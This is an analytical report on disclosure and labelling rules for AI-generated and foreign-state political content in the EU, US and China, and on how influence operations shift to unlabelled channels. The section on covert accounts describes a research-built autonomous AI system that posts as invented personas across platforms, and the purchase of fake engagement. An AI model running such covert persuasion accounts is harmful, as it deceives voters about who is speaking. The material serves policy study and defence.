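Teaching people about AI may also help them resist political persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief intervention gave some protection. Like the training that made Facebook users look for state media labels, it takes more of an audience's time than a label does.

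The port example shows why naming the operator could matter more than naming the AI. With the label "AI-generated", a reader who thinks highly of AI was 77% confident that the jobs were coming. If the label instead reads "Written by an AI system that Norland's Ministry of Trade operates", and the reader's estimate that the poster is biased rises from 20% to 90%, their confidence falls to 52%. They still think the AI is highly accurate, but that accuracy is little help if the ministry decided in advance what the AI would say.

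But a chatbot can offer dozens of facts to support its claim, and the RT experiments showed that detailed material can persuade people who know a foreign government is behind it. A Norland chatbot might therefore keep much of its influence after disclosure, particularly on subjects users know little about. It could also provoke more hostility than an article would, because a foreign ministry that answers a voter's personal doubts about an election may seem more intrusive than one that publishes its views.

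None of the experiments above named a foreign government as the AI's operator, so they can't show which reaction would dominate. Researchers could find out by giving three groups the same chatbot and telling one group nothing about it, another that it is an AI, and the third that it is an AI run by the Chinese government. With about 1,300 people in each group, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and a chatbot as persuasive as theirs, the test would reliably detect a one-quarter reduction in the chatbot's effect.

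## What labelling laws require and whom they bind

People may respond more to learning who is behind an AI than to learning that the source is an AI. The newest labelling laws, in the EU and China, mostly require telling people that AI is the source. Older or narrower laws on foreign agents and political adverts require speakers to name whoever is paying.

### AI content in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for providers, who develop an AI system and release it or put it into use under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The table summarises the duties relevant to political content, based on the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 50*. Each duty exempts uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

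| Duty | Who must comply | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Provider | Standard editing and minor changes |
| Disclose that AI generated or altered a deepfake | Deployer | None, but evident art, satire and fiction can use a less intrusive notice |
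| Disclose that AI generated or altered a published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

The marks are meant for software, so someone scrolling through a feed will learn of them only if the platform reads them and displays a label, or if that person runs the content through a detection tool, which providers must make available. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to, because a platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and lists prominent labels as one way to do so.

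The legal meaning of "deepfake" is broader than the everyday one. It covers any realistic image, audio or video that people could mistake for authentic, including depictions of people and places that do not exist but plausibly could. An AI-generated video of an invented docker at Norland's new port would count, even if nobody meant to deceive, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

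The exemption for text could cover many political messages. It applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text and at least checks its facts. A spell-check or a review by another AI is not enough. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility. A campaign that corrected its AI-written messages by hand, as Gallegos and colleagues did, and took responsibility for the result could probably publish them in the EU without an AI label. The exemption is also open to organisations outside the news media, so a foreign state broadcaster with an editor-in-chief could try to claim it.

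For chatbots, one prominent notice at the start of a conversation is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The guidelines require more of AI agents, which can act on someone's behalf by, for example, writing to strangers. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. If Norland's trade ministry used an agent to message voters about the port, the agent would have to name the ministry. This is the closest the EU's AI rules come to requiring disclosure of the operator, but it rests on the Commission's non-binding interpretation of Article 50, which itself mentions only the AI.

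### Dates, signatories and operators abroad

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before Article 50 took effect. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the start date of Article 50, except that providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. All the duties in the table therefore now apply. Deepfakes generated before 2 August need no label, but AI text generated before then does need one if it is first published after that date.

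The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out how to comply with the law. Signatories promise labels that people will notice under normal conditions and marks that are as hard to remove as they can make them (Munch, 2026). The code also offers an optional EU icon. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the section on marks, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. The 192 signatories for the section on visible labels include Lufthansa, Bulgari and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are on neither list. The law also binds companies that have not signed, but they must show that they comply in some other way.

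On paper, Article 50 reaches well beyond the EU. It covers foreign providers who offer a system in the EU or whose system's output people use there, and foreign deployers who foresee that their content will reach the EU. The European Commission says that posting a deepfake on the open internet meets this last condition. The main gap is that someone who makes a deepfake as a purely personal, non-professional activity has no duty to label it, even if they post it on social media, though a person who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional. An unpaid sympathiser of a foreign government can therefore post unlabelled deepfakes without breaking Article 50.

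National authorities do most of the enforcement and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Such a fine is a serious threat to Google but not to a foreign ministry with no assets in the EU.

### Political advertising in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, covers who paid for an advert, a question Article 50 mostly leaves out. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation* (2025), a political advert must carry a label and information about who paid for it, how much they paid and whether it targets a particular audience. The rules are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the advert.

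Foreign sponsors face a further restriction near elections. In the three months before a vote, advertising companies may sell political adverts about it only to sponsors who declare that they belong to a permitted group. Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force* lists these groups as EU citizens, certain permanent residents, and organisations based in the EU, unless someone outside the EU ultimately owns or controls them. Norland's government could not lawfully buy an advert about an EU election in that period, even with a label. At other times the regulation lets it advertise if the label names it as the sponsor.

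The regulation covers only political messages, which are those that come from parties, candidates and other political actors or are designed to influence a vote or the making of a law. It would cover a paid video urging the parliament of an EU country to approve a port deal with Norland, but not one about how beautiful Norland's coast is, although the TikTok experiment suggests that this kind of content can improve opinion of a country.

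### Influencers whom governments pay

*Sponsored by the State* (Annabell, Goanta and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither EU consumer law nor the EU's political advertising regulation fully covers influencers who work for governments. Consumer law requires influencers to disclose paid promotion of products, which do not include government policies. The political advertising regulation exempts official information from public authorities in the EU, unless they design it to influence a vote or a law. If a Dutch ministry pays an influencer to promote fireworks safety, the influencer probably has no duty under either law to disclose the payment.

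The exemption for official information covers only the EU's own institutions and member states, so a foreign government cannot use it. But if a foreign government's video promotes neither a product nor a position on a vote or a law, neither consumer law nor the political advertising rules clearly apply. Many of the influencer videos in the TikTok experiment, such as those about high-speed trains, would be hard to place under either, even if a government had paid for them. Consumer law does cover a video that promotes a hotel or a tour.

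Contracts can require disclosure where the law does not. Annabell and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain 1,302 pages about influencer campaigns by Dutch ministries. Most of the seven contracts they examined gave some instructions on disclosure, but influencers disclosed payment inconsistently. Among the posts still online that they could find, 41 used the hashtag "#ad" and 38 had no disclosure in the title or caption. Only 19 used a platform's own "paid partnership" tag. A contract for a finance ministry campaign said how to disclose the payment, but one of the seven surviving Instagram posts did not mention the payment.

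The ministries also had mixed motives. For one mental health campaign, the health ministry and its agency wanted a music video "that does not feel like an advertisement". These were elected governments promoting fairly uncontroversial causes, so a government that wants to hide its role has even less reason to insist on a clear notice.

Platforms also have their own rules. TikTok bans paid political content, including political posts that someone pays a creator to make. YouTube tells creators to declare paid promotion and then shows viewers a notice that does not name the sponsor. Instagram's "paid partnership" tag can name the partner. All these rules rely largely on creators to declare payments. Liberties' *Undue Influence(rs)* (2025), a policy paper from a European civil liberties network, calls the platforms' response to undisclosed political payments "superficial and inadequate".

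Influencers may also have duties when a paid post counts as political advertising. According to Liberties, the Commission's draft guidance treats them as publishers of political adverts, which would make them partly responsible for the label, as a newspaper is for the adverts it prints.

### Foreign agents in the United States

FARA, the US law on foreign agents, requires agents to disclose who is behind a message but not how it was made. They must include a statement naming the distributor and the foreign principal and telling readers that more information is available from the Department of Justice. They must also send the department copies of their material within 48 hours of starting to distribute it. The law exempts several groups, including people engaged only in ordinary commerce, academic work or the arts, and American-owned news organisations that no foreign principal directs.

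The duty to label under FARA applies to agents "within the United States". Companies that produce RT and CGTN programmes there have registered, but an editor in Beijing who uploads a video to TikTok has no such duty. Any "state-controlled media" notice on such a video comes from TikTok's own policy.

Deliberately failing to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) can lead to five years in prison. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. An American influencer who secretly takes money from a foreign government is therefore less likely to be prosecuted than when the Tenet Media case began in 2024. The government can still ask a civil court to order someone to register.

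The Supreme Court upheld FARA's labels in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). At the time, the law called the material it covered "political propaganda". Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about acid rain and nuclear war, and feared that voters would think less of him if the government described the films that way. The Court reasoned that the law defined the term neutrally and gave audiences more information without stopping anyone from showing the films. Congress replaced the term with "informational materials" in 1995.

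### AI in American election adverts

Courts have been more sceptical of state laws on AI in elections. By late 2025 more than half of the states had passed one. Some, such as Minnesota's, ban certain deepfakes in the period before an election, while others require a disclaimer. Florida requires one when a political advert uses generative AI to show a real person doing something they never did, with intent to injure a candidate or mislead voters about a ballot measure.

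California passed three laws in 2024, and a federal court has struck down two:

- AB 2839 banned the distribution of deceptive AI content about candidates and elections near a vote, and allowed parody only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert, sued. The judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, partly because a label of the required size would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 the judge struck the law down for violating freedom of speech.
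- AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other items. The same judge struck it down in August 2025, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.
- AB 2355 requires political committees to state on an advert that AI generated or substantially altered it. Those rulings did not concern this law.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban. In January 2025, a federal district court refused to block it on procedural grounds, so the decision does not show whether such a ban is constitutional.

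Some AI labels on political adverts could still survive in court after the California rulings. AB 2839 covered both campaigns and ordinary people, and it banned content as well as requiring labels. A short factual notice required only of registered committees is easier to defend, because American courts have long accepted "paid for by" statements on campaign adverts. But a law limited to committees would not cover foreign trolls or anonymous accounts.

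### China's labelling measures

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025 and give platforms much more to do than Article 50 does. Companies that offer generative AI must add labels that people can see or hear to content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must then check for both, and label a post in one of three ways:

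1. If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If the metadata does not show this but the user declares it, the platform says that the content may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

China's hidden label also identifies the company that provided the AI service, but not the person or agency that ordered the content. EU marks need not identify the company, and the European Commission stresses that they concern how content was made, not who made it. Under the Chinese rules, a user can also ask the AI company for a file without a visible label. The company may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

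The measures apply to internet services in China. TikTok and YouTube don't operate in mainland China, so the measures do little for an American who sees a Chinese video on either platform, unless the video's hidden label is still intact and the platform chooses to read it.

### What legislators want from labels

The stated aim of these laws is seldom to make content less persuasive. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, on Europeans' "right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see. A label can satisfy that right without changing anyone's opinion, as when someone learns that Norland paid for a post but supports the port deal as much as before.

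Other aims of the AI Act do depend on how people react. Its chatbot notices are meant to help people decide how far to trust AI and avoid relying on it too much. The Act also aims to reduce fraud and impersonation, where a label may be more useful than in politics. Someone who learns that a relative's voice on the phone is synthetic has an immediate reason not to send money, whereas an argument about tuition fees can be just as good if an AI wrote it.

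The preamble to the EU's political advertising regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) lists fair elections and protection against foreign interference among the reasons for transparency. Records of who paid can help with both even if voters never read the labels, because journalists and regulators can use the records to trace a campaign's money.

Disclosure rules also give prosecutors a charge to bring when the speech itself is legal. In the United States, praising a foreign government is legal, as is most false political speech, but failing to register as a foreign government's agent can be a crime. In the Tenet Media case, prosecutors charged two RT employees with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money, so they did not have to prove that any video was false or had persuaded anyone. Machine-readable marks could also help platforms and researchers identify AI content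 in bulk.

### Four cases

The table applies the EU and US rules to four posts about Norland's port. "Payer" includes a government that produces the content itself.

| Case | EU: disclose the AI? | EU: name the payer? | US: disclose the AI? | US: name the payer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's state broadcaster posts a realistic AI video | Yes | Only if it aims to influence a vote or a law | Only under some state laws, mainly if it depicts a candidate | Only if an agent in the US distributes it |
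| An influencer whom Norland pays reads out a script written with AI help | No | Only if it aims to influence a vote or a law | No | Usually, if the influencer works in the US |
| A covert account uses an open-weight model to reply to voters | Yes | Yes for AI agents, according to the guidelines | In California, if it aims to influence a vote | Only if the operator works in the US |
| A domestic party runs an AI-generated video advert | Yes, if it is realistic | Yes | In many states, if it is deceptive or depicts a candidate | Yes |

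Under the EU's rules, the video in the first case could carry the label "AI-generated" without mentioning Norland. The broadcaster could avoid even that label by using a cartoon that nobody would mistake for real footage. If the video did urge voters to support the deal, the political advertising regulation could apply even though no money changed hands, because it also covers campaigns that an organisation produces in-house.

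AI rules barely apply to the influencer. A video of a real person speaking is not a deepfake, and any machine-readable mark in the script disappears when the influencer reads it aloud. If the influencer also posts the script as text, it doesn't need a label as long as someone has properly checked its content and a named person is responsible for it. Viewers would most want to know about the payment, but whether the influencer must disclose it depends on where they work and what they ask for in the video. If the post is political, it would break TikTok's rules even if the influencer disclosed the payment.

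The covert account has more duties under Article 50 than the influencer does. The company that published the open-weight model may have none, because Article 50 applies to complete AI systems and the European Commission exempts open-source components that are not themselves systems. Whoever builds the account around the model is then both the provider and the deployer, and must mark the account's output and tell people that they are talking to an AI. Since 2019, California has similarly forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. An operator who uses a fake Texan persona is unlikely to obey either rule, and a regulator has to find the operator before imposing a fine.

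The domestic party must disclose the most of the four. In the EU, its advert must label a realistic AI-made video as such and state who paid and how much. In the United States, the party must say who paid, but whether it also needs an AI label depends on the state. The party is also the easiest of the four to punish, because it has a registered name, a bank account and candidates who want to avoid a scandal.

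## Where influence operations go when they are labelled or banned

A foreign government that wants to avoid a label can use people and accounts that labelling rules don't cover. Governments used intermediaries long before any platform labelled state media, so when a covert campaign follows a label or a ban, the restriction may not have caused it. To show that it did, researchers need to know what the government was doing beforehand and what it would have done without the restriction.

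### Tactics older than labels

*The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a Soviet campaign in which the KGB used a newspaper in India to claim that AIDS had come from an American government laboratory. Other outlets repeated the claim until it reached the CBS Evening News. Fake accounts are also older than labels. Kao cites studies of a covert campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter around the 2016 US election, before YouTube introduced its notices in 2018.

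The pro-Beijing owner of Taiwan's China Times group bought it in 2008, also long before labels. Taiwan's ban on Chinese state broadcasters gave Beijing a reason to look for such an outlet, but a ban can't be the only reason Beijing uses local media. Kao also cites research on its use of local media in the United States, where CGTN can operate openly.

Labels have not driven the large state broadcasters off the platforms. RT kept posting on YouTube for four years after notices about its Russian funding appeared, until YouTube blocked its channels in 2022. CGTN still runs Facebook pages with a state media label. The labels may have led both broadcasters to put more effort into covert work, but no study appears to have measured this, whereas the evidence on bans is better.

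At least one move was plainly a response to a ban. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik on 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Three days later, RT's parent company registered swentr.site, an address that the block did not cover and that hosted a complete copy of RT's website. Readers could still see that they were reading RT, so the move evaded the ban without hiding the source.

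### RT articles on other websites

Most of the copies of RT articles that Schafer and colleagues found were on sites with no proven link to RT. They took 1,547 articles that RT published in English in 2023 and searched for matching text with four search engines and two other tools, once from the United States and once from Belgium. After they discarded weak matches, 386 domains remained. The Belgian searches never returned RT's own website, but they did return 3,019 links on 316 domains to identical or nearly identical articles, about two for every article RT had published in the sample.

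Some of these sites named RT as the source of the articles. The news aggregator Ground News advertises the variety of its sources. Azerbaycan24, one of the sites that appeared most often, tended to put the credit at the end of an article, and others gave none. Man Stuff News ran RT's world news among posts about grilling and off-road cars. On YouTube, which had banned RT's channels, automated voices read RT's articles aloud. A label on RT's own account doesn't appear when its articles are republished in these ways.

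The searches from the United States, where RT's website was still available, found copies on 330 domains, and almost all of the most frequent domains appeared in both countries. The ban therefore can't fully explain the copying. Many sites may use the articles as free material to attract visitors and sell advertising. Schafer and colleagues could not determine why the sites copied the articles or whether RT knew about the sites, and they had no count from before the ban to show whether copying had increased.

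The study also measured whether copies were available, not how many people read them. The researchers searched for RT's own articles, which few voters would do. But their tool collected only the first 40 results from each search engine and was likely to miss translations, so there are probably more copies than they found. This kind of displacement can happen without any decision by the operator, because other people move the content and RT has little reason to object.

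### The EU ban

The best causal evidence comes from *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026). When the ban took effect, Twitter blocked RT and Sputnik for users in the EU but not in Britain or Switzerland. The researchers collected tweets about the war by 146,633 users in those two countries and five EU countries, from 22 February to 15 March 2022, and used an AI model to classify each tweet as pro-Russia, neutral or anti-Russia. They then compared the change in EU users' tweets with the change in the other users' tweets.

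Opinion in the EU might have turned against Russia for other reasons, such as the arrival of refugees, so the researchers also tested whether pro-Russia posting fell more among EU users who had interacted with the two outlets, or with someone who had, than among other EU users. A general change in opinion should have affected both groups.

| EU users | Change in pro-Russia tweets | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
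|---|---|---|
| All users | −13.6% | −19% to −8% |
| Users connected to RT or Sputnik | −21.7% | −32% to −10% |
| Frequent pro-Russia posters | −14.5% | −26% to −1% |

The last row tests displacement most directly. These users had posted pro-Russia tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban, so they were well placed to fill the gap. They posted less after the ban, though the interval nearly reaches zero, so the true fall could be very small. A substantial rise is unlikely. The most active pro-Russia posters did not get detectably more likes, replies or retweets per tweet. Russia's state news agency TASS did not noticeably increase its pro-Russia output, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small increase.

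Nearly all of the overall fall came from tweets that did not mention or link to RT or Sputnik. Caesmann and colleagues suggest that the outlets had given other users stories to share and shown them which ones had official approval. One finding supports this explanation: the share of EU users' tweets on the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17% relative to users elsewhere. If they are right, a well-known state outlet is hard to replace because its unofficial supporters depend on it too.

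The result covers only two weeks on one platform. The comparison ended when Britain introduced its own ban on 18 March, and a government needs more than a fortnight to recruit influencers or build a network of websites. RT and Sputnik may also have turned their attention to countries where people could still see them. Mentions of the outlets rose by about a third in Britain and Switzerland, and if pro-Russia posting rose there as a result, the comparison overstates the fall in the EU. Without French users, the estimate for connected users is less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

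In *Blocking the information war?*, Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024) studied a more committed audience over a longer period. They tracked 492 public Facebook groups in Western Europe that regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy sites, from three months before the ban to three months after it. Sharing of RT and Sputnik collapsed. A few other pro-Russian sites, such as Donbass Insider, were shared somewhat more but remained marginal.

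Some activity may have moved to Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. Among the 50 Telegram channels the groups linked to most, the number spreading pro-Russian claims about the war rose from 7 to 14. But the war had begun only six days before the ban and would have drawn people to such channels anyway, and the study had no comparison group outside the EU. The pro-Russian channels were also less popular than the rest. In German groups they received an average of 187 shares, compared with 243 for all the leading channels. According to the article's abstract, links to alternative platforms increased after the ban, but according to its results section, they were high throughout and did not increase.

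Both studies suggest that the ban reduced pro-Russian content on the platforms they examined, and that other accounts and outlets there did not fully replace it. Neither can show what happened on private channels or a year later.

### Tenet Media

State Affairs reports that distributors dropped RT in 2022 and that RT then allegedly began to fund Tenet Media in secret. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, the payments ran from about October 2023 to August 2024 and came to $9.7 million, nearly 90% of Tenet's bank deposits. The money passed through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. The note on one $318,800 transfer described it as a purchase of iPhones. These are allegations, and both defendants were at large when the department announced the charges in September 2024.

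The delay of about a year and a half is consistent with displacement, since such an operation takes time to arrange. Displacement this slow would not show up in two weeks of tweets. But Russia had been running covert campaigns in the United States for years while RT was still on American television. The loss of RT's distributors may have made this operation more attractive or freed money for it. The indictment doesn't have to establish either, because such a motive is irrelevant to the charges.

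The commentators were allegedly among those deceived. Two of them, with more than 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers, agreed to make videos under their own names. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, they were told that the company's sponsor was a private investor named Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. One of them asked for a profile of him during contract negotiations, so even someone who tries to check a sponsor may get a false answer.

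RT could allegedly influence the videos without the commentators' knowledge. One of the accused employees posed as an outside editor, and the other posted hundreds of videos, or had them posted, under invented names. After the attack on a Moscow concert venue in March 2024, the second employee asked one of the company's founders to focus on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle". According to Courthouse News, the founder replied the next day that a commentator would be "happy to cover it". Viewers would have seen a familiar American host giving an opinion, and could not have learned of RT's role from a label that accurately named the host.

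The operation reached many people, but fewer than its budget might suggest. Its videos averaged about 8,000 YouTube views each, which is very few for a company that had hired hosts with millions of subscribers. However, a few popular videos may account for most of those views, and the figure excludes views on TikTok, Instagram and X. Nobody has measured whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

### A newspaper with a well-known slant

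The owner of the China Times group had said openly that he wanted to promote friendlier views of China, and critics had for years accused the group of taking Beijing's instructions and money. If public knowledge of an outlet's slant works like a label, Kao's field experiment during Taiwan's 2020 election shows how well a disclosed source can persuade.

Kao estimates that the political news won over 15.9% of participants who had not at first intended to vote for Han Kuo-yu, Beijing's preferred candidate. That estimate applies to people who spent at least a minute a day on the site. The shift was largest among people who had been paying little attention to politics, and it came mainly from voters who had no party or were friendly to China.

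Every article had the words "China Times" in small text, and participants saw it repeatedly over two weeks. Support for Han rose by 20.3 percentage points between the two surveys in the group that read political news. It rose by 8.7 points in the group that read entertainment news under the same name, about the same as the 7.7 points in the group that read nothing, so the name alone did not win votes for him.

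But a newspaper's name only partly discloses the source, because readers have to rely on what they already know about the owner. The China-friendly readers whom the articles persuaded were also less likely than sceptics to see the group as an arm of the Chinese government. Since everyone saw the same name, the result is weak evidence that a clear label would fail to make the articles less persuasive.

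Kao also estimates that Han's share of the vote would have been 1.7 points lower without the group's website. That is probably too high, because Kao counts each of about two million visits from social media and other sites as a different person, although many people must have visited more than once. Kao then assumes that these visitors were as easy to persuade as participants who had read the site nearly every day for a fortnight, even though someone who follows one link from Facebook reads much less of it.

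### Covert accounts run with AI

AI lowers the cost of moving to unlabelled channels. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga built a system in which AI models wrote posts, made matching pictures and videos of an invented person, and published them on seven platforms. Once set up, the system ran without human help. Ten euros would pay for thousands of images or hundreds of videos.

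The same report includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles discussing the incident and judged 22% of them to be fake. Many of the fake profiles had AI-generated pictures and plausible local names, and some posed as media figures. The fake profiles played down the incident, shifted blame away from Russia and attacked Poland's leaders. Cyabra finds that newer fake accounts post fewer messages to each other and more replies to journalists and influencers, who already have a real audience.

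Since such accounts won't label themselves, the platform would have to label them, but the machine-readable marks in AI content can be missing or lost by the time a post appears. Text is particularly hard to trace, and a short comment in natural Polish gives a reader few clues to its source. Cyabra's figure of 22% depends on its own detection method, which outsiders can't easily check. The figure also counts profiles, so it doesn't show how many Poles saw or believed the comments.

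Fake accounts can also boost a labelled channel instead of replacing it, as Goldstein and DiResta describe. The researchers in Riga bought likes, comments and shares, then looked at what else the accounts that delivered them were doing. On Facebook, hundreds of these accounts followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources, one of which was labelled "China state-controlled media". The researchers could not tell who had paid for these followers, but a government that uses labelled channels and fake accounts at the same time has not moved from one to the other.

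### What it costs to move

How much an operator loses by moving depends on the channel it moves to.

Reaching people through trusted hosts costs far more than reaching them through anonymous accounts. Byline Times (2024) reports that $8.7 million of RT's money went to Tenet's content creators, one of whom allegedly received $400,000 a month for four weekly videos. Using advertising accounts bought from a dealer, the researchers in Riga got 206,234 views for €130. Each view cost about a thousandth of what RT allegedly paid per YouTube view. But the views are not equivalent, since an advert that someone scrolls past lacks the trust that a favourite commentator has earned. Moving a campaign to anonymous accounts therefore saves money but gives up much of what makes influencers persuasive.

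Platforms have also become better at removing fake accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement in autumn 2025 and identified about 30,000 accounts that delivered it. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of them, up from 13% in 2024. This average weights every platform equally and would be about 43% without Russia's VKontakte, which removed 96%. The other platforms ranged from 82% on X to 4% on TikTok.

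An account's activity can stay online after the account is removed. Four weeks after researchers bought fake engagement, 84% of it was still online on Instagram and 79% on Facebook. About three quarters of the orders arrived within three days, down from 96% a year earlier, but most fake engagement still arrives while a post is new. The researchers conclude that manipulation remains cheap, but that operators now have to spend more for the same result. They used only non-political posts, so platforms might respond faster to a campaign about an election, or more slowly to one that is more carefully disguised.

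The loss of audience is harder to measure. The encyclopaedia article *Censorship in the European Union* cites a 2022 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in which EU traffic to websites associated with RT and Sputnik's parent company fell by an average of 74% after the ban. In the port example, moving was worthwhile only if Norland kept more than two thirds of its audience, and these websites kept about a quarter of their EU traffic. But the figure leaves out people who read RT's articles on other sites or followed it on Telegram. It also comes from a ban, which left the outlets no choice. An operator facing only a label can test a new channel first and keep the old one if the audience doesn't follow.

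RT avoids most of these expenses and legal risks when other sites copy its articles. No one has shown that RT pays Man Stuff News, and a site that reprints an article for the advertising revenue is hard to prosecute as part of a conspiracy. Copying may involve so little expense and risk partly because it reaches so few people, but this is a guess without traffic figures for the 386 domains.

Legal liability mainly affects people whom a court can reach. The two RT employees face charges that carry maximum sentences of five and twenty years, but a trial is unlikely while they stay in Moscow. An American company that takes the money has more to lose, as does an outlet that needs a licence. In November 2020, ten months after the election, Taiwan's regulator ended the broadcasting licence of one of the China Times group's television channels. Kao thinks the decision probably reflected concern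 about influence from Beijing. Governments can find new fronts, but each prosecution or lost licence gives the next local partner a reason to ask for more money or to refuse.

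## What AI labels do to honest speakers and unlabelled content

Covert operators can ignore AI labelling rules, but most candidates, newsrooms and health agencies will follow them. If audiences rate content lower because it has an AI label, the rules disadvantage the speakers who follow them. Labels may also change how people judge unlabelled posts. A fake without a label may look more genuine when other posts have labels, and a politician caught on tape may find it easier to claim that AI made the recording. There is good evidence that audiences penalise honest speakers for AI labels, mixed evidence that labels make unlabelled fakes more believable, and little evidence that they help politicians deny genuine recordings.

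### True and human-written headlines

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed about 2,000 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true. For each story, participants saw either the original headline or one by ChatGPT. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" appeared on all, some or none of ChatGPT's headlines, depending on the group. In one group, it also appeared on some headlines written by people.

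Participants rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them, on six-point scales. Across both questions, the label lowered ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.17 points. When the label was wrongly applied to headlines written by people, ratings fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. True headlines lost about as much as false ones, so the label did not help readers tell them apart. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, and the label removed nearly all of that advantage.

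In a second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. They could no longer detect the penalty when they said AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they said AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the penalty was about as large as with no explanation. Readers evidently assume that a labelled text had no human supervision.

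That assumption is unfair to a newsroom that uses AI for a first draft. It would be fairer under the EU's rules, which exempt properly checked text, so the label would appear mostly on unchecked text. Realistic AI images have no such exemption, so a label could still mislead people about a picture that an editor chose carefully.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 other experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. Wang and colleagues found that their ChatGPT notice made readers less interested in learning about universal basic income. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made correct science posts less credible and misinformation more credible. Altay and Gilardi's larger study found that AI labels made both true and false headlines less credible,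 so the increase for misinformation needs to be replicated.

### Disclosing AI use or being found out

Honest speakers might avoid the penalty by not mentioning AI, but they risk a larger one if someone finds out. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) showed 1,500 Americans four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on subjects such as skin cancer and antibiotics. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts, but some participants saw a badge and caption reading "This message was generated by AI" or "This message was edited by AI". Others saw no mention of AI or a statement that the CDC had not used it. A final group saw no mention of AI until after they had viewed the posts, when they read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided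 not to disclose it.

Disclosing AI use alongside the post lowered the message's credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The CDC's trustworthiness barely changed (−0.01), but it fell by 0.51 when people learned about the AI afterwards. The late disclosure also told people that the AI use had been concealed and that the press had exposed it, so the 0.51 drop doesn't measure dislike of AI alone.

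An agency that wants to protect its reputation therefore has good reason to disclose. The confidence interval for disclosure with the post includes a loss of trustworthiness of up to about 0.17 points, a third of the loss from being found out. Even with a loss that large, an agency that hid its AI use would lose more trust on average if the chance of discovery were above one in three. A fake account has no lasting reputation to protect, so its operator doesn't have this reason to disclose.

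Disclosure also reduced learning. Long and colleagues report that people who saw the label retained 17% less information, but the 17% in their statistical model is a fall in the odds of a correct answer, which is a smaller loss. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly on average. A 17% fall in the odds from that rate lowers the score to about 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight.

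The word "edited" did no better than "generated", whereas Altay and Gilardi found that limited AI use carries no penalty. However, they gave participants a definition, tested them on it and then repeated it. A single word on a badge evidently doesn't convey as much, and a social media post has little room for more. Telling people that the CDC had not used AI brought no detectable gain over saying nothing, so speakers who avoid AI may not benefit from saying so.

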